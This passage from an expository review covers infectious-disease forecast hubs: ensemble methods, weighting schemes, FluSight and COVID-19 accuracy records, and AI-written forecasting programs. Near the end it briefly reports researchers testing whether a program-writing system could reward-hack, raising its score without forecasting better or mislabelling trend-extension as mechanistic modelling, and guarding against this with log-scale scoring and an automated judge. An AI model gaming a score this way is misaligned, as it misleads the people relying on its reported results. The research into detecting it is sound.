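The *quantile mean* averages the models' values at each probability level, so the ensemble's 75% quantile is the average of the models' 75% quantiles. The *quantile median* takes the middle value at each level. The *linear pool* averages probabilities instead of admissions. For each possible number of admissions, it averages the probabilities that the models gave to that number or fewer.

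The mean and the median differ most when one model's forecast is far from the rest. If three models have median forecasts of 100, 110 and 400, the mean of these is 203, which is not close to any of them, and the median is 110. The median is the better forecast if the 400 comes from a software fault, but it is too low if the third model is the only one to correctly predict a surge.

The quantile mean and the linear pool differ most when models disagree. Suppose one model's forecast is a normal distribution centred on 100 and another's is centred on 200, each with a standard deviation of 10. The quantile mean is a normal distribution centred on 150, still with a standard deviation of 10. Its 95% interval runs from 130 to 170, a range that both models considered very unlikely. The linear pool has two peaks, at 100 and 200. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of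 the models' variances plus the average squared distance of their centres from 150:

10² + 50² = 2,600, and √2,600 ≈ 51

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* that the quantile mean assumes the forecasts are imperfect estimates of one true distribution, so the differences between them are noise that should cancel out. The linear pool instead assumes the forecasts are alternative accounts of the future, any of which could be right, so disagreement makes the ensemble less certain.

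The next table shows the results of all three methods for the models with medians of 100, 110 and 400, assuming each forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20.

| Method | 2.5% quantile | Median | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile mean | 164 | 203 | 243 |
| Quantile median | 71 | 110 | 149 |
| Linear pool | 68 | 119 | 429 |

If hospitals report 115 admissions, the mean's interval does not contain that number. If they report 390, only the linear pool's interval contains it, but that interval is too wide to be much help in planning.

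The format of the forecasts affects which method is easiest. When FluSight collected bins, organisers could average the probabilities in each bin, which gives a linear pool. To pool quantile forecasts this way, software first has to estimate each model's full distribution by drawing a smooth curve between the quantiles and assuming a shape beyond the outermost ones. Shandross and colleagues found that the assumed shape usually matters little. Sampled trajectories are simple to pool, because organisers can combine all the teams' runs and keep the links between weeks in each run.

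To compare the methods on real forecasts, Shandross and colleagues combined 42 models from FluSight's 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons with equal weights. The quantile median had the best WIS, and its coverage was close to the stated levels. Two versions of the linear pool came next, with intervals that were too wide on average. The quantile mean was the least accurate. After admissions in California peaked in December 2022, it forecast a further steep rise. All the ensembles beat the baseline, and the linear pools did better than the median in a few weeks of rapid change, when their wider intervals included outcomes that fell outside the median's intervals. For longer-range scenario projections, where single models tend to be overconfident, a version of the linear pool has worked best.

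The original COVID-19 hub began with the quantile mean in April 2020 and changed to the median that July. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly because of a single extreme forecast. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths that a later version of the data spread over earlier weeks. Teams' forecasts from the first version differed by orders of magnitude.

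A median ensemble's prediction intervals tend to be about as wide as those of a typical component model, so if most models' intervals are too narrow, the ensemble's will be too.

### Which forecasts enter the ensemble

FluSight largely lets teams decide whether their models enter the ensemble, and teams state their choice in the metadata file. CDC takes the median of the models that teams put forward, which do not include the baseline. In the round of 2 December, the 53 forecasts that CDC could use came from 43 groups, so some groups had more than one forecast in the median.

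The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub had stricter rules, which its website still lists. A model had to supply every quantile and every horizon that the ensemble covered, so a team that forecast hospital admissions for 25 days could enter the 14-day ensemble but not the 28-day one. Cumulative deaths can fall only through data corrections, so forecasts of them had to assign at most a 10% chance to a decrease in the first week.

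Between December 2020 and July 2021 the hub also checked whether admissions forecasts were plausible. In the later version of this check, a model's average forecast for the first week had to lie within four standard deviations of the past week's average, with the standard deviation calculated from the last 14 days. If a state had averaged 20 admissions a day with a standard deviation of 3, the hub would have accepted average forecasts from 8 to 32. A forecast of 40 would have been left out, even if admissions did then double.

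Ray and colleagues warn that any screening rule could exclude accurate forecasts, because at times only one or two models have correctly forecast exponential growth. Using the median makes screening less necessary, since a faulty forecast can move it only slightly. The hub stopped inspecting death forecasts by eye the same week it adopted the median.

### Learning weights from past seasons

An *untrained* ensemble treats all its models alike, while a *trained* ensemble uses past scores to choose or weight them. The clearest early success for training was the FluSight Network of 2017-18, in which four research teams pooled the 21 models that Reich and colleagues studied. The network used *stacking*, which chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score in past seasons.

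The teams produced forecasts for the seven seasons from 2010-11 to 2016-17 using, as far as possible, the data available at the time. They compared five ways of weighting the models, from equal weights to a separate weight for each of the 1,617 combinations of model, target and region. For each season, they chose the weights using the other six seasons and scored the ensemble on that season. The score was the average probability that the ensemble gave to values near the outcome.

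| Weights | Number of weights | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One per model | 21 | 0.400 |
| One per model for weekly targets, one for seasonal targets | 42 | 0.406 |
| One per model and target | 147 | 0.404 |
| One per model, target and region | 1,617 | 0.400 |

The differences are small, but extra weights soon stop helping. Seven seasons of data are too few to estimate 1,617 weights reliably. The network had promised beforehand to use whichever version scored best, and it entered the one with 42 weights in the 2017-18 challenge.

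For the weekly targets, only eight models received more than a negligible weight, and the highest weight was 0.42. The most accurate single model, Delphi-Stat, received no weight. It was a combination of other Delphi models that were already in the pool, so including it added nothing. A model's weight therefore doesn't measure how accurate the model is on its own.

The 2017-18 season was unusually severe, with peaks in some regions more than 20% higher than any on record. The stacked ensemble scored 0.337, higher than any of its component models and higher than CDC's simple average of 28 submitted models, which scored 0.321. It ranked second of 29 entries, behind a combination of forecasts made by people. Most of the models in CDC's average were not in the network, so part of the difference in scores could come from the choice of models. But the stacked ensemble also beat an equally weighted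 combination of its own 21 components, which is better evidence that the weights helped. CDC used the network's ensemble as its main forecast in 2018-19.

This kind of stacking needs years of forecasts from the same models for the same target. No such record exists for a new disease, and FluSight's earlier record no longer applied once it replaced influenza-like illness with hospital admissions as its target.

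### Weights from recent scores

The COVID-19 hub had to learn weights during the epidemic. Ray and colleagues calculated each model's relative WIS over the previous weeks and gave it a weight that falls exponentially as the score gets worse:

weight of a model = exp(−θ × its relative WIS) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all models

The rate θ (theta) sets how strongly the ensemble favours good scores. Suppose three models have relative WIS values of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

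| Rate θ | Model at 0.8 | Model at 1.0 | Model at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each week, the organisers tried many rates and kept the one that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over a training window of recent weeks. After testing several settings, they chose a 12-week window and included only the ten best models.

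The ensemble then takes a weighted mean or a weighted median of the forecasts. The weighted median is roughly the value at which the models' weights reach one half when added up from the lowest forecast. The weighted median protects against an extreme forecast only while no model has more than half the weight. In the row for a rate of 3, the first model alone would largely determine the result.

From January 2022 the hub therefore capped each model's weight at 0.3. It did this by considering only rates at which every weight stayed below the cap, rather than by trimming weights that were too large. For example, if one of ten models has a relative WIS of 0.8 and the others are at 1.0, the best model's weight is 0.17 at a rate of 3 and reaches 0.3 at a rate of about 6.7, so the hub would not have considered higher rates. Ray and colleagues compared caps from 0.1 to 1 on past forecasts. For cases,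 caps of 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best scores, with most of the gain around the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or more made little difference, because weights rarely got that large.

For deaths, a few models were consistently good, and the trained ensemble beat the untrained median in nearly every week. The hub made it the official death forecast in November 2021. For cases, the trained ensemble did worse than the untrained median when Ray and colleagues tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. In July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, forecast the rapid growth of the Delta wave. Its scores became excellent and its weight rose. It then forecast continued growth as the wave was ending, and within weeks it had the worst scores of all. Much the same happened with the JHUAPL-Bucky model in the Omicron wave.

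A trained ensemble always has this delay, because a model gains weight only after it has forecast well for some weeks. Near a peak, the models that have recently done best are often those that extrapolate growth, so the ensemble gives them the most weight just before their forecasts go wrong. Death forecasts suffered less because reported cases gave the models early warning of a turn.

Trained ensembles also did worse than the untrained median in Europe, for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left many countries with few forecasts to combine.

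### CDC's test on three influenza seasons

CDC and its academic partners tried the same weights on influenza admissions in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, published in April 2026. They built six trained ensembles, one mean and one median for each training window of two, four and six weeks, and kept the cap of 0.3. They calculated weights for the national forecast separately from those for the states, using only the data available each week. They included a model in a given week only if it had a forecast for that week and every week of the training window.

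The table shows each ensemble's WIS relative to the untrained median that FluSight publishes. Values below 1 are better than the untrained median.

| Ensemble and window | National 2022-23 | National 2023-24 | National 2024-25 | States 2022-23 | States 2023-24 | States 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
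| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

At least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median in every column, but none beat it in all six. The best national ensemble was different each season. The two-week mean came closest to beating the untrained median consistently, scoring better in five columns, but in the sixth its WIS was more than twice as high.

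In the national forecasts for 2022-23, all three trained means did worse than the baseline, which scored 1.43. The trained medians used the same models and stayed near 1, so the likely cause is a few extreme forecasts with substantial weight. Capping each model's weight at 0.3 doesn't prevent such forecasts from distorting a mean. If a model with that weight forecasts 100,000 admissions too many, it raises the ensemble's forecast by 30,000.

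Picking the best of six ensembles after the season also overstates the benefit of training, because CDC would have to choose one in advance. The previous season's best ensemble would often have been a poor choice. The four-week median was the best national ensemble in 2022-23 but the worst of the six in 2023-24. The six-week median was the best in 2023-24 and the worst in 2024-25. Among the state ensembles, the two-week median repeated its success in 2023-24, but the six-week mean went from first to last the season after.

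Training improved coverage in the states. In 2022-23, the untrained median's 95% intervals contained 81% of state outcomes, while the trained ensembles' intervals contained 82% to 88%. In 2024-25, the untrained median's intervals contained 91%, and the trained ensembles' intervals contained 93% to 95%.

CDC's researchers concluded that the untrained median may remain the better choice until one trained method performs best more consistently. Training also has practical drawbacks. Models change from year to year, so the weights have to be estimated from scratch each season. The comparison covered only the weeks after teams had submitted forecasts for at least six weeks, which left out much of the rise in 2022-23, when influenza came early. Because models needed complete submissions to be included, the state ensembles combined only four to nine of that season's 26 models in any week.

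The researchers suggest that short windows work better in changeable seasons and long windows in steady ones. In the 2024-25 season, which had several peaks, the two-week ensembles did best. But three seasons are too few to test this idea, and forecasters don't know in November whether the coming season will be changeable or steady.

### Adaptive weights

An ensemble can start each season with equal weights and update them as evidence accumulates. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes a version for FluSight that uses the CRPS to update the weights of a linear pool separately for each location after the first week. Among the methods compared, it had the best overall score in 31 locations and the worst in three. The test covered only one-week-ahead forecasts from teams that had submitted every week, so it avoided the missing forecasts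 that a working hub has to handle.

Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, weighted the models in an ensemble with methods borrowed from the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The weights favour models that have recently done well but leave some chance for the others, in case conditions change. The researchers combined ten standard models of daily US cases over three COVID-19 waves. Three of their adaptive ensembles had the lowest average WIS, though a plain average was competitive in several settings. They used their own models and the final, corrected data, so the weights never relied on early figures that were later revised. They regard the method as a complement to simple ensembles.

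### Correcting the ensemble near a peak

No set of weights can remove an error that all the models share. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026), the agency noted that forecasts had again become less accurate during rapid changes in admissions. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, correct the combined forecast itself. Their method, *epimodulation*, builds in the fact that an epidemic slows as it uses up the people who can still catch the disease:

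corrected forecast = original forecast × exp(−θ × total forecast up to that week)

The researchers estimate θ, the speed of this slowing, from how earlier forecasts turned out. Suppose an ensemble forecasts 500, 600, 700 and 800 admissions for the next four weeks, and θ is 0.0002. The running totals are 500, 1,100, 1,800 and 2,600, and the corrected forecasts are 452, 482, 488 and 476. The original forecast rises throughout, but the corrected one peaks in the third week.

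Gibson and colleagues applied the correction to every quantile of the COVID-19 hub's four-week ensemble for the 50 states, from June 2021 to May 2023. It improved the forecasts by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks, with little effect at other times. They tested it retrospectively, so the figures don't show how well it would work in a live hub. Since the correction can only lower a forecast, it can't help at the start of a season, when admissions are rising faster than the ensemble predicts.

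## Judging how accurate hub forecasts have been

FluSight has forecast hospital admissions for five seasons. In each season, the ensemble beat the baseline and most of the teams' models, but at least one team's model did better than the ensemble. Forecasts were least accurate when admissions changed quickly, which is when hospitals most need them.

### FluSight's record since 2021

| Season | Models ranked | Models that beat the baseline | Ensemble's result | Best model |
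|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd | CMU-TimeSeries |
| 2022-23 | 18 | 12 | 5th | MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH |
| 2023-24 | 28 | 19 | beaten by one model | UMass-flusion |
| 2024-25 | – | – | WIS 9% above the best | PSI-PROF |
| 2025-26 | 39 | 12 (in every place) | 7th | Google SAI Ensemble |

The first two rows come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which counts the ensemble and the baseline among the ranked models. Of the models teams submitted, 5 of 21 beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 11 of 16 in 2022–23.

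In 2021-22, about three quarters of the teams' models did no better than a forecast that repeated last week's number. Teams had very little admissions data to learn from, because hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until 2 February 2022. The season was also unusual, with a second wave from February to June.

The better result in 2022-23 doesn't prove that the models improved, because the baseline is easier to beat when admissions rise and fall quickly. Influenza admissions rose early and steeply that autumn, peaked at 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January.

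The ensemble's WIS was 18% lower than the baseline's in 2021-22 and 23% lower in 2022-23. Its medians improved on the baseline by less. They missed the reported figure by an average of 20.8 admissions in 2021-22, against 24.1 for the baseline (14% lower), and by 71.0 in 2022-23, against 80.1 (11% lower). Much of the ensemble's advantage comes from its intervals, and over a whole season an official who reads only the median learns little more than they would from last week's figure.

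According to CDC, the ensemble did better than 27 of the 28 models in 2023-24, and the baseline did better than nine of them. Relative scores were generally better in populous places such as Texas and California than in Alaska or Puerto Rico. Small counts fluctuate by chance, which probably leaves less for a model to predict.

Delphi compared 2024-25 forecasts by average WIS on ordinary counts. PSI-PROF, from Predictive Science, had the best average at 128.6. Delphi's own entry, CMU-TimeSeries, scored 139.7 and the ensemble 140.8. The standard deviation of individual scores was larger than the averages, so the gap of less than 1% between CMU-TimeSeries and the ensemble doesn't show that either was better, and even PSI-PROF's lead is uncertain. A review by Hines and colleagues, covering six seasons of influenza-like illness and four of admissions up to 2024-25, placed CDC's ensemble among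 the top performers every year.

The ensemble placed fifth of 18 models in 2022-23 and seventh of 39 in 2025-26, moving from outside the top quarter to inside the top fifth. CDC reports that it was also one of only 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

This steadiness is the ensemble's main strength. In 2021-22 its relative WIS ranged from 0.58 in its best place to 1.08 in its worst, and in 2022-23 from 0.63 to 1. Across all models, relative WIS for single places ranged from 0.46 to 12.58 in the first season and from 0.32 to 12.35 in the second. The ensemble ranked in the better half of the models for nearly four in five combinations of place, date and horizon. A state official who can't know which model suits their state can use the ensemble with little risk of a terrible forecast.

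### COVID-19 deaths and cases

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths have a good record. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 27 models that had submitted regularly to the original US hub and found that two thirds beat the baseline. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecast of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with an error at 20 weeks three to five times the error at one week.

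The European hub collected forecasts of both cases and deaths in 32 countries, so the accuracy of the two can be compared directly. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers the year from March 2021. The ensemble scored better than 91% of the models' forecasts of deaths and 83% of their forecasts of cases. Its performance on deaths held steady from one to four weeks ahead, but on cases it got worse with each further week.

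Case forecasts in the United States failed more visibly. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts from 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models beat the baseline over the whole period, but coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. They concluded that even the most accurate case forecasts were unreliable in key phases, and advised officials to use other indicators alongside them.

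The difference comes from the lag between cases and deaths. A forecast of deaths two weeks ahead is mostly about people already in the case counts, whereas a forecast of cases two weeks ahead is mostly about people who haven't caught the virus yet. How many of them will catch it depends on how fast the virus spreads in the meantime, which can't be read from earlier case counts. The number of cases also depends on how many people get tested, which can change for reasons unrelated to the epidemic.

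Accurate death forecasts therefore show that models can predict the deaths from a wave once it has appeared in the case data, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that models can predict the wave itself.

Influenza admissions resemble cases more than deaths in this respect. People who need hospital care for influenza usually get there within a week or two of infection, so many of the patients counted in a forecast for horizon 2 or 3 have not yet been infected when the team submits it. As expected, FluSight's accuracy falls quickly with the horizon. In 2021-22 and 2022-23, the scores and 95% coverage of the ensemble and most of the teams' models got worse at longer horizons.

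### Why forecasts fail at turning points

Season after season, CDC reports that the ensemble's prediction intervals miss rises and falls. In 2023-24 the 50% intervals missed the rise in November and the fall in January, and coverage was lowest for the peak week, which ended on 30 December. In 2025-26 the peak came in the week ending 27 December, and both the 50% and the 95% intervals missed the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. Missing the 95% interval is worse because the forecast gives outcomes outside it only a 5% chance.

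Forecasts have placed epidemic peaks both too late and too early. The COVID-19 models that had forecast the Delta wave best kept predicting growth after it had peaked. Delphi found that in 2024-25 its own influenza models, and the good ones from other teams, forecast the downturn far too early. The German hub had the same problem that winter. According to Schienle, many models predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too soon, for example in late January instead of mid-February for hospitalisations with severe respiratory infections. Most of the German models still beat simple reference forecasts over the season, and their intervals were well calibrated overall.

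One reason for these failures is that small differences in growth compound. Suppose a state reports 1,000 admissions after several weeks of 30% growth. Four weeks later it will have 2,856 admissions if the growth continues, but 656 if admissions start falling by 10% a week. The data up to the forecast date are the same in both cases, so the team has to use past epidemics to judge how likely a turn is. The admissions series is only a few years old, and each state usually has one main peak a season, at about the same time as most other states. A model trained on so few seasons will tend to forecast another season like them. The 2024-25 influenza season was both higher and longer than earlier ones, which may be why so many forecasts predicted a decline too soon.

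The way a median ensemble combines forecasts can also flatten a peak. Suppose three models all forecast a peak of 1,000 admissions but disagree about the week:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Model B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Model C | 300 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Median | 400 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The ensemble never goes above 600, although every model forecasts a peak of 1,000. Each weekly median may be a sensible forecast for its own week, but anyone who reads the four medians as a single curve will underestimate the peak. Summarising many simulated epidemics week by week flattens a single model's curve in the same way.

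Data revisions add to the problem, since Delphi's experiment with corrected data showed the largest gains during the rise and around the peak.

### The narrow intervals

A forecaster who can't tell when the turn will come can still submit a wide interval. The hubs' intervals have mostly been too narrow, and the FluSight ensemble's coverage shows where the trouble lies:

| | 2021-22 | 2022-23 |
|---|---|---|
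| 50% intervals, whole season | 48% | 56% |
| 95% intervals, whole season | 86% | 81% |
| 95% intervals one week ahead, worst week | 75% | 29% |
| 95% intervals four weeks ahead, worst week | 62% | 15% |

The ensemble's 50% intervals were about right, so it described ordinary weeks well. Its 95% intervals were too narrow to cover enough of the unusual weeks. Few teams did better. In 2021-22, only two of the 23 ranked models had 95% intervals that covered at least 95% of outcomes, and one model's covered 13%. In 2022-23, the highest coverage was 89%. Delphi also found overly narrow intervals in 2024-25 for influenza and, to a lesser extent, for COVID-19.

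A season's average coverage can hide how poorly a model's intervals perform when admissions or deaths are changing rapidly, which is when accuracy matters. Suppose a model's 95% intervals cover 97% of outcomes in 26 quiet weeks and 50% in four weeks of rapid change. Its coverage over the season is 91%, which looks close to the intended 95%.

This probably happens because teams base the width of their intervals on their models' past errors, which come mostly from weeks when little changed. The WIS doesn't encourage it, because the score is proper and a team that thinks a sudden turn is likely does best by widening its intervals. Delphi's simplest model, which extends the trend of the last four weeks in a straight line, is an extreme case. Its scores at and after the peak were either very good or very bad, so intervals based on its typical error would have been far too narrow in the weeks when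 it failed.

Delphi also split the 2024-25 influenza season into phases, counting as "peak" the period in which a state's admissions were at least half of their maximum. Models scored about twice as badly in that phase as before or after it. Some of this difference is due to scale, because Delphi scored ordinary counts, and errors in counts tend to be larger when admissions are higher. Scale may also partly explain why hardly any model had very low (good) scores around the peak.

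### Whether last year's best model is a safe choice

Hubs publish an ensemble partly because a model that ranks high one year may not rank high the next. The 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons provide a small test of this, because ten of the teams' models were ranked in both. The table gives their relative WIS.

| Model | 2021-22 | 2022-23 |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 |
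| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| SigSci-TSENS | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| SigSci-CREG | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| *FluSight ensemble* | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two weakest models stayed at the bottom, and the four strongest all beat the baseline again. Past scores therefore help predict later ones, at least from one season to the next.

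Past scores are much less help in picking the best model. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH did slightly worse than the baseline in the first season and was the best model in the second. In the first season, it ranked in the top quarter of models for 39% of its forecasts, but its 95% intervals covered only 63% of outcomes, so it was penalized heavily when outcomes fell outside them. Seven models in 2021-22 and five in 2022-23 were similarly uneven, with most of their forecasts in either the best or the worst quarter.

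An official who relied each year on the previous season's best model would have used CMU-TimeSeries in 2022-23 and done better than the ensemble, with a relative WIS of 0.67 against 0.77. In 2023-24 the official would have used MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH and done worse than the ensemble, which only UMass-flusion beat that season. A different model has ranked first in each of the five seasons. An official could reasonably use past rankings to avoid the weakest models, but they are a poor guide to which model will come first.

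Hines and colleagues found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, with a statistically significant correlation in four seasons. Teams may learn from taking part, or those with poor results may drop out, which would make the experienced teams more accurate on average even if no team improved.

The 2021-22 results suggest that dropping out explains at least part of the correlation. Eleven of that season's models are missing from the next ranking, because their teams stopped, changed models or submitted too few forecasts. The median relative WIS of those eleven was 1.39, compared with 1.03 for the ten that stayed. All ten improved relative to the baseline the next season, which fits the learning explanation, but the baseline was also easier to beat that season.

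### Which types of model have done best

Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models in the seasons when FluSight forecast influenza-like illness. Since the switch to hospital admissions, they found no consistent difference between the types. Combinations of models did better overall in both periods.

The recent winners have been different types of model. CMU-TimeSeries, the best of 2021-22, was statistical, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH was mechanistic, and UMass-flusion combined machine learning with a statistical model. The evaluation of the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons also showed that the weaker models included every type.

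CDC lets a model have more than one type label. MIGHTE-Nsemble, the fourth-best entry of 2022-23, counted as statistical, machine learning and ensemble. If such a model does well, comparing types can't show which part of it made the forecasts accurate.

Machine learning models at first had mixed results forecasting admissions. In 2022-23, MIGHTE-Nsemble was the only one among the leaders, with a relative WIS of 0.73, while VTSanghani-ExogModel scored about the same as the baseline, at 0.98. These models had few examples to learn from because the admissions series was short. UMass-flusion got around this in 2023-24. Two of its three components use gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The modellers trained these components on all states together and added two older influenza series to the admissions data,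 which gave them far more seasons to learn from. The model's success probably came more from training on more data than from machine learning itself, since Delphi used a similar idea in its statistical models.

### Forecasts made by people

Some entries come from human judgement, and they have performed surprisingly well. The entry that won the 2017-18 influenza challenge combined forecasts made by people, and a human-judgement entry had the best coverage during the steep rise of autumn 2022.

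*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared case and death forecasts from a crowd of researchers and volunteers with those from an ensemble of the models submitted to the German and Polish hub. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's WIS was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. The crowd's prediction intervals were also too narrow.

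This split is consistent with the difference between the two targets. A model can calculate future deaths from the cases already reported, a calculation people do badly in their heads. For cases there is less to calculate, and a person can consider things a model doesn't represent, such as news of a new variant or a coming holiday.

Forecasting months ahead is harder. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025) gives the combined forecast of forecasters on a public prediction website before the last season began. They thought influenza would most likely peak in the week of 4 January, and gave a 30% chance of a peak in February or March. It peaked in the week ending 27 December, about two weeks earlier than they thought most likely. That is a fairly small error for a forecast made in October, though one season can't show whether 30% was the right probability.

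### Models written by AI

Google researchers have automated the work of building a forecasting model. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). It uses a large language model to write programs for any task that a computer can score:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the score, and writes a program.
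2. ERA runs the program and scores the result.
3. ERA picks one of the programs written so far for the language model to revise. It prefers those with good scores but also gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.
4. The cycle repeats. Improvement usually levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

The researchers scored forecasts of COVID-19 admissions with the WIS. They gave ERA the short public descriptions of eight models in CDC's COVID-19 hub, and it wrote versions that beat six of the originals. The two versions that did worse lacked outside data that the originals had used. The researchers then had a language model merge the ideas behind pairs of these models, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both of the models they combined. The most successful hybrids tended to join different kinds of model, such as a simple average of past seasons and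 a machine learning model that could focus on short-term departures from that average.

Fourteen of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the hub's ensemble, but the test covered only three weekly rounds. Three rounds provide very little evidence because states' errors in the same week are similar, and anyone who tries dozens of strategies on so few rounds should expect some to look good by luck.

The main test covered the whole 2024-25 season. ERA repeatedly chose a model by its performance over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast the next period. Its average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the hub ensemble's 29.1.

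Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that nearly all of this improvement came from the data. The Google team had worked with data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had corrected them, whereas the teams in the hub had to forecast from the first reports. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last figure before the forecast later changed, and compared the two WIS averages in each group:

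| Later change to the last figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the hub ensemble did equally well where the data hardly changed after the first reports. ERA did much better where the first reports had misled the hub's teams. The round dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the total difference, and reports are especially unreliable over the holidays. ERA may have had a small real advantage in the middle rows, but those rows also contain some leakage, so the table doesn't show how large it was. Bracher and Funk still call it impressive that the system matched the ensemble, and they recommend testing new methods in live rounds.

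*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports on forecasts that Google submitted during the 2025-26 season, before the outcomes were known, so they could not use later corrections to the data. The new version of Google's system combined many machine-written models instead of selecting one. It matched or beat CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, even though there was little past RSV data to learn from, and Bracher and Funk note that it ranked first for all three. Reich, whose group built much of the hubs' infrastructure, is a co-author of the paper. CDC's own influenza evaluation also ranked the model first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day CDC published it.

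This is the strongest evidence so far for AI-written forecasting models, because the forecasts were made under the same deadlines and with the same faulty data as everyone else's. But it covers only one season, and the winners have changed across five seasons, so it makes sense to wait for the next season's results before expecting the model to stay first.

Martinson and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a system that writes thousands of programs to improve a score can raise it without forecasting better. They found that scoring on the log scale prevented this. They also added an automated judge that checks whether a program written to follow an epidemiological theory does so. Without this check, a program could be labelled a mechanistic model but only extend the recent trend.

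Better language models seem to produce better forecasting programs. When Aygün and colleagues ran ERA on an influenza task with different language models, the best WIS was 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the main experiments, and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both scores come from the validation data used in the search, so the gain in new weeks is probably smaller.

The work of writing models has limited how many places and diseases hubs can cover, and automation could reduce that work sharply. Automation would do less to improve the forecast that CDC publishes. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google among the contributing teams, but the FluSight ensemble is a median that weights all its models equally, so one excellent model among dozens barely changes it.

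## Checking whether a forecast helps a decision

A forecast helps a health department only if it changes what the department does, for example by leading it to call in extra nurses, order antiviral drugs or warn the public a week earlier. The scores described so far compare forecasts with later data, so they don't measure whether the forecasts changed any decisions.

### What health departments have done with forecasts

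The best-documented use of hub forecasts is communication. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019), written by CDC staff and state and local health officials, reports that CDC used FluSight forecasts in talking points for partners, weekly summaries for its leadership and public messages about the timing of the flu season. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that CDC published weekly summaries of that hub's forecasts from April 2020 and that the CDC director sometimes used them in public briefings. CDC stopped publicising the case forecasts on 22 December 2021, early in the Omicron wave, because they were unreliable.

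Lutz and colleagues wrote that forecasts "could" guide staffing, hospital capacity, treatment stocks and, in a pandemic, school closures. But they had no quantifiable data on how end users worked with the forecasts. CDC still says that forecasts "can be used" for such decisions, but does not name on its page any hospital or department that has used them this way.

The documented cases of this kind come from models built for one place or government:

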